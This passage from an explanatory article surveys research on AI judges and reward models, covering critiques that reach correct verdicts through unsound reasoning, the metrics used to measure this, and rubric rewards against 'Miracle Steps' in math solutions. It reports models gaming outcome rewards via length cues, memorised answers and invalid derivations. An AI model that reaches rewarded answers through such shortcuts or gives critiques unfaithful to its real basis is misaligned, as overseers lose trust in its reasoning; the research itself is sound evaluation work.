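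*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also compares the vocabulary two judges used in their critiques of the HelpSteer3 validation pairs. The judge rewarded only for its verdict used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, and it favoured words such as "comprehensive" and "clear". The judge with the same training plus a reward for resembling human critiques used 4,436. This fits the shift towards generic praise, but the paper gives no count from before training, so the gap could come from the second judge's vocabulary growing rather than the first one's shrinking.

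### When verdict-only training improves the reasoning

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) also used a two-valued verdict in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, but got the opposite result. Their judge reasons about a mathematical solution, marks each step as valid or invalid, and marks the whole solution as correct or incorrect. Only the verdict on the whole solution affects the reward.

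After training on about 3,200 solutions, the judge was much better at checking steps. Fan and colleagues tested it on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step or indicate that there is none. One 4-billion-parameter model improved from 63.8 to 77.7 out of 100, and a version built to reason at length improved from 60.3 to 85.2. When the first model gave its labels without written reasoning, its score rose by only 0.7 points.

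So a two-valued verdict isn't enough to make reasoning deteriorate. In mathematics, finding the wrong step is often the most reliable way to tell that a solution fails, so better checking leads to more correct verdicts. Fan and colleagues express this as a lower bound on how much the judge's written reasoning reveals about the steps:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

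Here $Z$ is the written reasoning, $Y$ is the true validity of each step, $D$ is the correct verdict, and $R$ is the model's internal representation of the input before it starts writing. Each term is an amount of information or uncertainty, measurable in bits.

- $I(Z; Y \mid R)$ is the information about the steps that the reasoning adds to $R$.
- $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the correct verdict before the judge starts writing. It is small if a cue in the input already gives the verdict away.
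- $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate $P_e$. It is small if the judge makes few errors.
- $H(D \mid Y, R)$ is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain even if the validity of every step were known.

The bound guarantees much less for preference judging. Length and format are visible before any reasoning, which reduces the first term on the right. Judges also make many errors on preferences. With A and B equally likely to be correct, the first term is at most 1 bit. A judge that is right 75% of the time loses 0.81 bits to the error term, which leaves at most 0.19, whereas up to 0.71 bits would remain at 95% accuracy. Finally, even a complete list of true facts about two answers may not settle which one people prefer, because people also have to weigh those facts against each other. Correct verdicts are therefore poor evidence that the critiques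 are good, though a weak guarantee doesn't mean the critiques will be bad.

Fan and colleagues also found a case in mathematics where the benefit didn't last. As Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained, its verdicts improved quickly, but its step checking peaked early and then got worse. They suggest it had learned to predict whether a solution was wrong without working out where. A version of the model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both. On transcripts of AI agents using tools, the average gains in finding the first error were only 2.5 to 5.4 points. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, which may leave no clearly wrong step to find.

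### Changing the verdict instead of scoring the critique

Developers could try to make lucky verdicts rarer without assessing critiques, for example by using a finer score. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains a judge to assess whether AI agents' responses leak private information and which of two responses people prefer. The judge scores the preference from −2 to +2, and its reward depends on how close that score is to a target from human annotators.

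Guessing the exact score is harder than guessing A or B, but rewarding near misses offsets much of that difficulty. Suppose the reward falls linearly from 1 for an exact match to 0 for a miss of four points, and all five target scores are equally common. A judge that always answered 0 would earn 0.7 on average without reading the responses.

Scoring answers on a finer scale also doesn't help if the reward stays binary. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a version of J1 that scores each answer separately from 0 to 10. Its reward is 1 if the better answer gets the higher score and 0 otherwise, so a judge that ranks the answers correctly by luck still gets the full reward.

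Another option is to allow ties. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the e-commerce company Shopee, uses a judge that rates an answer as better than, similar to or worse than a reference answer. If all three verdicts were equally common, random guesses would be right a third of the time, and the lucky share in the earlier example would fall from 33% to 25%. The team added the third verdict to prevent errors in the policy's training signal, not to improve critiques. Chen and colleagues tested allowing ties on individual criteria and found little effect on overall accuracy, which averaged 79.7% with ties and 79.4% without.

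A stricter test presents each pair in both orders. One version of J1 is rewarded only if both verdicts are correct, which a judge guessing at random would achieve a quarter of the time. In the example, the lucky share falls to 20%. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) uses a milder rule that keeps the ordinary reward and adds a bonus if both verdicts are correct.

The stricter rule made J1 more consistent. Whitehouse and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter judge on each pair in both orders. With the stricter rule, it was right both times on 43.9% of pairs with objectively correct answers, up from 39.1% with ordinary rewards, and on 45.4% of JudgeBench pairs, up from 42.0%. They did not measure whether its critiques improved. There is little reason to expect the rule to discourage cues such as length, because swapping the answers doesn't change which is longer. If unsound critiques follow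 a cue that is right 70% of the time, the false-positive share stays at 41%.

A longer reasoning budget gives the judge more opportunity to check the answers. Lai and colleagues found that models built to reason before answering usually had lower spurious correctness than their ordinary counterparts. For Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, the rate was 34.9% with long reasoning and 44.8% without. But DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose with reasoning on all three test sets, including from 24.9% to 29.5% on HelpSteer3. Some of these models also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. RRM-32B reasons at length and was trained to judge with an outcome reward, yet its rate on HelpSteer3 was 59.0%, the highest of any model compared.

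## How false-positive reasoning is measured

Measuring false-positive reasoning requires deciding whether the critique behind each correct verdict is sound. Because the benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of pairs, researchers use a model to check this, usually by comparing the judge's critique with a reference critique. By late 2026 four such measures were in use. They differ in what they use as a reference, how they compare the two critiques and which verdicts they include, so the same judge can look twice as bad on one as on another.

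### Outcome-process inconsistency

Wang and colleagues introduced this measure in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They used the HelpSteer3 validation set, in which human reviewers explained their preferences in writing.

1. The judge assesses each pair, and only the correct verdicts count.
2. Another model extracts the core arguments from the human critique $h$ and from the judge's critique $c$, leaving out nitpicks.
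3. The model compares the two sets of arguments. Precision $P$ is the share of the judge's core arguments that the human critique also makes. Recall $R$ is the share of the human's core arguments that the judge also makes. The F1 score combines them:

$$S(h, c) = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

4. The critique passes if $S$ is above 0.5 and fails if it is 0.5 or less.

Outcome-process inconsistency (OPI) is the share of correct verdicts whose critiques fail:

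$$\text{OPI} = \frac{\text{number of items with } \hat{l} = l \text{ and } S(h,c) \le 0.5}{\text{number of items with } \hat{l} = l}$$

Extra arguments lower precision, which can make a good critique fail. Suppose the human critique makes one core argument and the judge makes that argument plus two others. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is exactly 0.5, so the judge's critique fails, even if both extra arguments are true. If the human makes two core arguments and the judge makes one of them, F1 is 0.67 and the judge's critique passes. Extra arguments only count if the extracting model classifies them as core, but the measure still tends to favor short critiques.

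When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the critiques, OPI was 26.10% for Gemini itself, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for the 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Wang and colleagues also tested models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and found that a correct answer almost never came with an invalid solution. This fits their argument that judges often reach the right verdict by luck because there are only two to choose from. But the two results aren't fully comparable, because in mathematics Gemini checked the whole solution against a known one, without the F1 cutoff.

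### Spurious correctness and the Fidelity Score

The spurious correctness rate (S-Corr) of Lai and colleagues is also a share of correct verdicts, but it has no F1 cutoff. Their meta-judge picks out the deciding factors in the reference critique, checks whether the judge's critique names them, and outputs $v = 1$ for a pass or $v = 0$ for a fail. With $N$ items in total,

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{number of items with } \hat{l} = l \text{ and } v = 0}{\text{number of items with } \hat{l} = l}, \qquad \text{F-Score} = \frac{\text{number of items with } \hat{l} = l \text{ and } v = 1}{N}.$$

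The F-Score, short for Fidelity Score, is the share of all items that the judge gets right with a sound critique. It has no connection with F1. The definitions imply that

$$\text{F-Score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{S-Corr}).$$

On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B has an accuracy of 74.1% and an S-Corr of 40.0%. The identity gives 0.741 × (1 − 0.400) = 44.5%, which matches the published F-Score. The other HelpSteer3 results also satisfy the identity up to rounding, except those for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on. Its accuracy and S-Corr imply an F-Score of 54.6%, but the published figure is 54.0%.

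A judge can have a low S-Corr because it gets few items right. Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest S-Corr on PPE-Preference, at 1.6%, but it agrees with only 62.7% of the labels. Its F-Score is therefore 61.6%, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 64.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning at 62.7%. The F-Score is the better measure for choosing a judge. Lai and colleagues found that it tracked the quality of policies trained with the judges much more closely than accuracy did.

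### Rationale consistency

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues measure how many of the human reviewers' reasons a judge finds.

1. GPT-5 splits the reviewers' comments on a pair into atomic reasons, each making one specific criticism. It merges duplicates and drops vague remarks, neutral statements and points on which the reviewers contradict each other.
2. Before its verdict, the judge lists its own reasons in order of importance. Every judge has to list the same number, such as five, so that a long list gives no advantage.
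3. A matching model compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. A reason that only says which answer is better, without locating the problem, scores 0.
4. Each of the judge's reasons can match at most one human reason. This prevents a single broad remark from earning credit several times.
5. The total score for the pair is divided by the number of human reasons, and the results are averaged over all pairs.

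In symbols, $s_{ij}$ is the score for matching human reason $i$ with judge reason $j$, $\pi$ is a one-to-one matching, and $n_k$ is the number of human reasons for pair $k$:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{n_k} \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} s_{ij}$$

The preprint of the same paper works through an example with two pieces of fan fiction about the manga *Naruto*. The reviewers had three criticisms of the first story. It gave a dragon the same name as one of the human characters, it strayed from the prompt, and it barely described the planet where it was set. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly chose the second story, but its closest comment to any of these criticisms was that the first had "a Hinata dragon". That earned 0.25 for the first criticism and nothing for the other two, so its score was 0.25/3, or 8.3%. A version of DeepSeek-R1 made all three criticisms and scored 100%.

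Wang and colleagues built two test sets for this measure. HelpSteer3-Atomic has 1,000 pairs, 250 each from general, coding, scientific and multilingual tasks. Each pair has three to seven human reasons, 4.37 on average. CW-Atomic has 207 creative-writing pairs, including stories, essays, film reviews and popular science articles. Annotators listed several errors in one article, including that the writer turned a laser device called Oz into a "Professor Oz".

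Rationale consistency is not a rate of false-positive reasoning, because it includes pairs on which the verdict was wrong and gives partial credit instead of sorting critiques into sound and unsound. It does not penalize an invented reason, except that the reason takes up a place on the judge's list. A perfect score isn't always possible, because a judge limited to five reasons can recover at most five of seven.

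### Common Correct F1

S-Corr and OPI are calculated from each judge's own correct verdicts, so two judges may be scored on different pairs. Suppose two judges each get 600 easy pairs right, with unsound critiques on 120 of them. The stronger judge also gets 100 hard pairs right, with unsound critiques on 50. Its rate of unsound critiques is 170/700, or 24%, against 20% for the weaker judge, although its critiques of the easy pairs are just as good.

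Common Correct F1 (CC-F1), which Li and colleagues use in *EnGRICH*, avoids this problem by including only the set $C$ of pairs on which every compared judge is right. For judge $j$,

$$\text{CC-F1}_j = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i \in C} \text{F1}(h_i, c_{ij}),$$

where $h_i$ is the human critique of pair $i$ and $c_{ij}$ is the judge's. There is no cutoff, so a small improvement in a critique raises the score. The drawback is that $C$ depends on which judges are in the comparison. Adding one weak judge removes the pairs it gets wrong, which are likely to be the harder ones, and can change every other judge's score. CC-F1 therefore can't be compared between papers.

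The measures can diverge widely. Suppose a human gives four reasons for preferring answer A. A judge also prefers A and gives five reasons, two of which match the human's.

| Measure | Result for this critique |
|---|---|
| Outcome-process inconsistency | Precision is 0.4, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.44, so the critique fails if all the reasons count as core. |
| Spurious correctness | The critique passes if the two matching reasons include the deciding ones. |
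| Rationale consistency | It scores 0.5, above the average of every model that Wang and colleagues tested. |
| Common Correct F1 | It scores 0.44 if the other judges also chose A. Otherwise the pair drops out. |

### How often judges fail

Lai and colleagues provide the widest set of rates. Most of their results are in the table below, ordered by S-Corr on HelpSteer3.

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | S-Corr, HelpSteer3 | S-Corr, RewardBench 2 | S-Corr, PPE-Preference |
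|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 77.5% | 20.5% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9% | 24.9% | 13.9% | 24.0% |
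| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 77.5% | 29.5% | 18.9% | 26.2% |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1% | 32.9% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 16.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| RM-R1-DS-32B | 73.2% | 50.7% | 25.0% | 46.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

On HelpSteer3, the judges' accuracy varies by less than seven points, while S-Corr ranges from 5.6% to 59.0%. RRM-32B and GPT-5 with reasoning have nearly the same accuracy, but more than half of RRM-32B's correct verdicts come with critiques that fail the check, compared with about one in nine of GPT-5's. The two RM-R1 judges also have similar accuracy, but one has a much higher S-Corr. That judge started from a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the starting model may matter as much as the training as a judge.

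Reasoning before answering usually lowers S-Corr, but not for DeepSeek-V3.2. With reasoning on, it got slightly more verdicts right on all three datasets, but fewer of those correct verdicts had a sound critique. On RewardBench 2, for example, its accuracy rose from 90.2% to 91.9% while its F-Score fell from 77.7% to 74.5%. The model may have worked out the deciding point in its private reasoning and left it out of the critique, but the published results don't settle this.

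Wang and colleagues tested 19 models for rationale consistency, and the best scored only about 0.4. They report results on both test sets for nine of the models.

| Judge | HelpSteer3-Atomic | CW-Atomic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.279 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.293 | 0.257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.288 | 0.332 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.282 | 0.303 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.264 | 0.242 |
| GPT-4o | 0.253 | 0.222 |
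| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.242 | 0.190 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.217 | 0.191 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 | 0.177 |

Each pair had an average of 4.37 human reasons, so GPT-5's score of 0.359 means it found about one and a half of them per pair. o3-mini found fewer than one, and its score was almost 50% below the larger o3's, though the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate.

The models in both tables came out in 2024 and 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger. In the first table, S-Corr falls as models improve. If that trend continues, newer models should have lower rates. Li and colleagues published more recent results in October 2026, but for small judges built on 2025 models. The OPI of their 12-billion-parameter judge ranged from 17.14% to 25.81%, depending on how it was trained.

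The lower figure isn't comparable to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 26.10%, because Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the critiques, and their judge had been trained on human critiques from the same dataset.

Their results also depend heavily on what counts as agreement. The judge with an OPI of 17.14% had a CC-F1 of only 19.36 out of 100. Yet if about 83% of its correct verdicts have an F1 above 0.5, the average F1 of its correct verdicts must be above 0.41, or 41 out of 100. The slightly different sets of pairs used for the two metrics can hardly explain such a gap. CC-F1 probably compares all the points in the two critiques, while OPI compares only the core arguments.

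### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro has two different rates

On HelpSteer3, 26.10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts have an unsound critique according to OPI, but only 12.4% according to S-Corr. At least three differences between the measures could contribute to this gap.

S-Corr's meta-judge looks for the deciding factors and doesn't penalise a critique for making other true points. OPI does penalise it, because the extra points lower its precision. Gemini 2.5 Pro may well name the deciding point among several others, which would pass Lai and colleagues' S-Corr check but could fail OPI's F1 cutoff.

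OPI uses the human critiques themselves as its reference. S-Corr uses a single critique that Gemini 3 Pro merged from three reviewers' comments. Its instructions were to accept the reviewers' findings as fact, follow the majority, and put objective errors ahead of matters of taste. The merged critique is tidier than the original comments and probably closer to what another language model would write.

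Gemini 2.5 Pro was the meta-judge of its own critiques for OPI, while Gemini 3 Pro assessed them for S-Corr. If models are lenient towards their own work, self-assessment should have lowered the OPI figure, so it probably doesn't explain why that figure is higher.

OPI isn't always stricter than S-Corr, though. RM-R1-DS-32B has an S-Corr of 50.7%, while its 7-billion-parameter relative has an OPI of 44.24%, and it would be surprising if the larger judge wrote worse critiques. S-Corr may penalize thin critiques more than OPI does and thorough ones less, which would spread the judges further apart. Rates from either measure are therefore most useful for comparing judges within one experiment, and they don't support general claims such as "a quarter of correct verdicts are lucky".

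### Problems with the references

Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the references for S-Corr and served as the meta-judge, was also one of the judges under test, and it had the lowest (best) S-Corr on all three datasets. Its lead is most suspicious on PPE-Preference, where it wrote the references from the labels alone, without human comments. Its S-Corr was 71% lower there than on HelpSteer3, while the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning were only 30% to 41% lower. Gemini 3 Pro also predicted the PPE-Preference labels less accurately than Qwen3-14B did, but when it agreed with a label, its critique almost always matched the reference it wrote itself.

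Gemini 3 Pro probably deserves its place near the top, since it was also among the strongest models on rationale consistency, where people supplied the reasons and a Qwen model did the matching. However, its exact rates are probably too low.

Rationale consistency has a milder version of the same problem. GPT-5 rewrote the human comments as atomic reasons for HelpSteer3-Atomic, and it came first among the nine models in the table on that set. Gemini 3 Flash did the rewriting for CW-Atomic, where GPT-5 came third. GPT-5 may have phrased the reasons in ways that resemble its own critiques. Wang and colleagues point instead to Claude Sonnet 4.5's known strength in creative writing, which would explain why it came first on CW-Atomic. Having a different model rewrite the HelpSteer3 comments would help separate these explanations.

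Gemini 3 Pro also had to justify doubtful labels, because it wrote each reference with the label in view. On PPE-Preference, the most accurate judge in Lai and colleagues' test agreed with only 69.8% of the labels, so many of the references may give invented reasons for a vote that could easily have gone the other way. A careful critique may then fail because it doesn't contain those reasons. The meta-judge can't allow for this, because its prompt describes every reference as the work of a human expert.

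HelpSteer3 is the best of the three datasets in this respect, because its references start from what reviewers actually wrote. But reviewers also differ in their reasons. In one example from the preprint, a user insists that Margaret Thatcher hypnotised a minister. The combined list of reasons has three criticisms of the worse answer:

- It claims without evidence that another minister said he was "mesmerized" by her.
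- It doesn't directly reject the claim about hypnosis.
- It digresses into the difference between metaphorical and literal language.

Going by the comments in the example, one reviewer made the first and third points, another made only the first, and the remaining reviewer came closest to the second. None of them would have scored more than about two thirds if tested as a judge, so a rationale consistency of 0.4 is less alarming than it seems. It would be better to compare a judge's score with that of a new human reviewer who lists reasons for the same pairs than with 1.0.

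Lai and colleagues argue that alternative valid reasons matter little in practice, since strong models rarely fail their check. But on pairs from the same dataset, the strongest models find no more than about 40% of the human reasons. Both results can hold if strong models usually identify the main reason and miss most of the others. Their argument would then hold for S-Corr, which depends on the deciding factors, but not for measures that count every reason.

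### How reliable the meta-judges are

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues tested whether models need a human critique as a reference to tell good critiques from bad ones. They labelled 49 critiques from HelpSteer3 as correct or incorrect. Each model assessed these critiques first without a reference, then by comparing their core arguments with those of the human critique.

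| Meta-judge | Accuracy without a reference | Accuracy with the human critique (core F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

Without a reference, GPT-5 mini did no better than random guessing, which would be right about half the time, and GPT-4o mini did much worse. GPT-4o mini may have accepted nearly every critique in a set where most were flawed. That would be a serious fault in a meta-judge, because false-positive reasoning often looks convincing until someone compares it with the answers.

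The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro without a reference is wide, from roughly 60% to 84%. But all three models improved by 18 to 47 points with the human critique, which is strong evidence that a reference helps. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and a newer one might need the reference less.

A meta-judge with 92% accuracy will still fail some sound critiques and pass some unsound ones. If its 8% error rate is the same for both kinds, a measured OPI of 26% would correspond to a true rate of about 21%. The correction is larger for better judges, since a judge with no unsound critiques would still have a measured rate of 8%.

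Lai and colleagues also compared their meta-judge, Gemini 3 Pro, with human annotators on 53 of Qwen3-14B's critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs. Its decisions agreed with theirs with an F1 of 0.90. This is evidence that the meta-judge can match a critique to a reference, but not that the references are right, because the annotators worked from the same ones. The check included no references written from labels alone, and no critiques by Gemini 3 Pro itself, where favouritism would be most likely.

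Matching seems to be easier than judging. GPT-OSS-120B fails Lai and colleagues' check on 37.9% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts, but as a meta-judge it agreed with Gemini 3 Pro with an F1 of 0.84 on that dataset and 0.91 on RewardBench 2. Qwen3-14B agreed with Gemini 3 Pro more closely than the larger Qwen3-32B did on all three datasets. If Gemini 3 Pro is biased towards a certain kind of critique, a model that agrees with it will share some of that bias.

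Rationale consistency has the strongest evidence of reliability. Wang and colleagues calculated the scores once with a Qwen model as the matcher and once with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The two sets of scores typically differed by only 0.006 and had an $R^2$ of 0.983, meaning that one set predicts almost all the variation in the other. The choice of matcher therefore makes little difference to a model's average score.

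The choice of matcher could still affect the score of a single critique. Errors can cancel out in an average over 1,000 pairs, so two matchers can give nearly the same average while disagreeing about many individual reasons. This is harmless when comparing models, but it matters in training, where each critique gets its own reward. A high $R^2$ also doesn't rule out a mistake that both matchers make.

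The model rankings are fairly consistent across datasets. The rank correlation between HelpSteer3-Atomic and CW-Atomic, which had different annotators and kinds of tasks, was 0.85, where 1 would be an identical order. The same four models lead on both sets, but in a different order. With only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. The measure seems good enough to separate GPT-5 from o3-mini, but not Claude Sonnet 4 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which differ by 0.005 on one set and rank in the opposite order on the other.

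## Process rewards for mathematical solutions and proof graders

Mathematics is a good place to test whether rewarding the reasoning works, because a step in a derivation usually either follows or doesn't, while people can disagree about why one story is better than another. Researchers have tried rewarding the reasoning of solvers, which can reach the right answer through a bad derivation, and of graders, which score proofs. A grader that gives a flawed proof the right low score but cites errors that aren't in it shows false-positive reasoning in the same sense as a preference judge.

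### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained one 70-billion-parameter model with a reward for the final answer and another to imitate human-written solutions. The models gave wrong answers at similar rates, 23.5% and 22.3%. Annotators checked the steps behind 200 correct answers from each model and found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the reward-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's. But the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would fall to 7.9% if both annotators had to see the error and rise to 31.7% if one was enough.

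The lowest error rates, from 3.4% to 4.4%, came from models that were trained to imitate human solutions and then used a reward model to choose among 96 attempts. Error rates were similar whether the reward model was trained on human labels for each step or only on whether the final answer was right. Reward models trained on final answers gave scores that agreed better with the human step labels than with the answer labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to GSM8K.

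Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with a reward for the final answer. The model then made four attempts at each of 170 problems from two American school competitions (AIME 2024 and AMC 2023), MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways bad reasoning had led to correct answers. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training checked the solutions and revised the list, which ended up with six types.

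| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| **Neglected preconditions:** the solver uses an operation without checking that it is allowed. | It divides by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$, but the solution is $x = 2$. | 34 |
| **Numerical coincidence:** an invalid method happens to give the right number. | It reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. | 22 |
| **Inductive overgeneralization:** the solver tests a few cases and declares a rule. | It checks that $n^2 + n$ is even for 1, 2 and 3, then claims this for every $n$. | 21 |
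| **Miracle Steps:** the correct result appears after confused or invalid steps, with no derivation. | It suddenly writes $x = 1003$. | 21 |
| **Unverified assumptions:** the solver assumes a special case that happens to be the right one. | It assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the largest area does occur there. | 18 |
| **Outcome irrelevance:** an error does not affect the answer. | It finds $x = -5$ instead of 5, but the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$. | 15 |

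One of the coincidences involves a process that reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The solver counted each of the three operations as a full application, so it undid the process twice instead of six times. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because applying the process twice returns any point to its original position, a property the solver never mentioned.

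The annotators judged the reasoning unsound in 152 of this model's 403 correct answers, or 38%. Stronger models also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues selected 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. On these problems, the reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary problems, because the set was chosen for the small model's unsound reasoning. The annotators also noted that o4-mini wrote very terse solutions, which may have counted against it.

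### Where Miracle Steps come from

A solver that produces the right answer without deriving it may already have access to that answer. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without written reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the problem set. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the correct one only 6.4% of the time.

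The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced Miracle Steps and 63% for those with other types of unsound solution. Mang and colleagues consider memorization from pretraining a likely contributor. The problems are too hard for a model of this size to solve easily without writing out the steps, and the candidate answers did not look like arbitrary guesses. But they describe the link as a correlation. With only 21 Miracle Steps in the sample, the 20-point gap could also be partly due to chance. It would be useful to compare the same figure for problems that the model solved soundly.

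Whatever its source, access to the answer lets a solver earn the full outcome reward without deriving anything.

### A conflict over how common the problem is

The 38% figure seems to contradict *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, in which Wang and colleagues found that correct answers in mathematics almost never come with invalid solutions. The human labels from Mang and colleagues help explain the conflict, especially when split by problem set. The table combines solutions from the model described above and a second model trained with the rubric reward described below.

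| Problem set | Correct answers checked | Unsound according to annotators | Unsound according to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 316 | 14% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% | 51% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45% | 52% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% | 58% |

Wang and colleagues tested only MATH-500, which has by far the lowest rate. Much of the conflict therefore comes from the choice of problems. But 14% is still not "almost never", so difficulty can't explain all of it.

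The standard of soundness probably matters as well. Both groups used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a checker. Wang and colleagues had it compare each solution with a known correct one. Mang and colleagues told it to look for errors, logical flaws and "imprecise points", and listed the six types. A solution that divides by $x$ without ruling out zero could pass the first check and still fail the second. Under the instructions from Mang and colleagues, Gemini flagged 30% of the correct MATH-500 answers, about twice as many as the annotators did. The two groups tested different solvers, so the instructions may not account for all of the difference between their results.

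Showing the checker a known solution may also make it lenient. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model label the steps of solutions, sometimes showing it the correct final answer. They report that the model anchored on this answer, passing flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and rejecting sound steps when it was wrong. This had little effect on the step checkers they trained on these labels. On ProcessBench, the checker trained on labels made with the answer scored 66.4 out of 100, while one trained on majority votes over 16 independent checks, made without the answer, scored 67.5. Mang and colleagues also gave Gemini the correct answer, so anchoring could have lowered both groups' figures.

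The larger weakness is in Wang and colleagues' argument for their result. A large number of possible answers makes blind guessing very unlikely to succeed, but it does little to stop a solver from reaching the correct answer through memorization, extrapolation from small cases or assuming the right special case. These shortcuts are common on hard problems, and an outcome reward reinforces them in mathematics much as it does in preference judging.

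### Scoring solutions against a rubric

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution. The score comes from a model they call a Rubric Reward Model (RRM), which is unrelated to the preference judge also called RRM. They built the model in three stages.

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point rubric for each problem. The instructions include an example about proving that four points form a square, which gives one point for stating a strategy, six for verifying the necessary properties and three for drawing the conclusion. A solution that shows only that all four sides are equal can't get full marks, because that is also true of a rhombus. The rubric has to accept any valid method and can't use vague criteria such as "rigor".
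2. Gemini scores solutions by the small model and by Gemini itself from 0 to 10 against these rubrics. When people checked 1,320 scores, they found 12 too high and 7 too low.
3. A 4-billion-parameter model learns to predict the scores. It first imitates Gemini's analyses and then trains by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = 1 - \frac{|s_{\text{predicted}} - s_{\text{Gemini}}|}{10}.$$

The rubrics target the six types of flaw. They require the solver to check the conditions for an operation, prove a general claim instead of testing examples, and show how each step leads to the next. The last requirement targets Miracle Steps.

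Mang and colleagues compared this rubric model with two alternatives at finding unsound solutions with correct answers. The rubric model had an F1 of 0.693. ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, an existing model that scores individual steps, had an F1 of 0.381. Qwen3-4B, given a description of the six types and told to answer yes or no, had an F1 of 0.549.

A rubric makes grading easier because the model only has to look for specific points instead of working out what a good solution needs. It also gives a more graded reward. The yes/no check had only two values, and the step scorer gave high scores too readily to separate the solutions well. With the rubric, 98.2% of the solutions that scored 0 were unsound, but so were 17.6% of those with a perfect score of 10.

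The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the rubrics, because the rubric model had trained on Gemini's scores, whereas the yes/no check used a small model with no such training. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a comparison with Gemini scoring solutions without a rubric, but they considered it too expensive. Scoring every step would take about 200 calls to Gemini per problem, while a rubric takes one.

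### What the rubric reward changed

Mang and colleagues trained the same base model for as long as the one rewarded for final answers, but with the rubric score divided by ten as the reward. They then measured how often at least one of $N$ attempts at a problem had a correct answer, and how often at least one had a correct answer that Gemini also considered sound. On AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts, the rate of sound correct answers rose from 26.7% with the outcome reward to 62.6% with the rubric reward. The gap between the two rates shrank from 31.2 to 21.3 points, which implies that the rate of correct answers also rose by about 26 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from reaching correct answers on more problems.

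Gemini wrote the rubrics and also checked the solutions, which could have favoured the rubric-trained model. The human labels show no sign of this. Gemini passed 1 of the rubric-trained model's 153 unsound solutions, compared with 8 of 152 for the model trained on final answers. It wrongly rejected about the same share of both models' sound solutions, 17% and 16%.

The same labels give a more modest picture of the change in reasoning.

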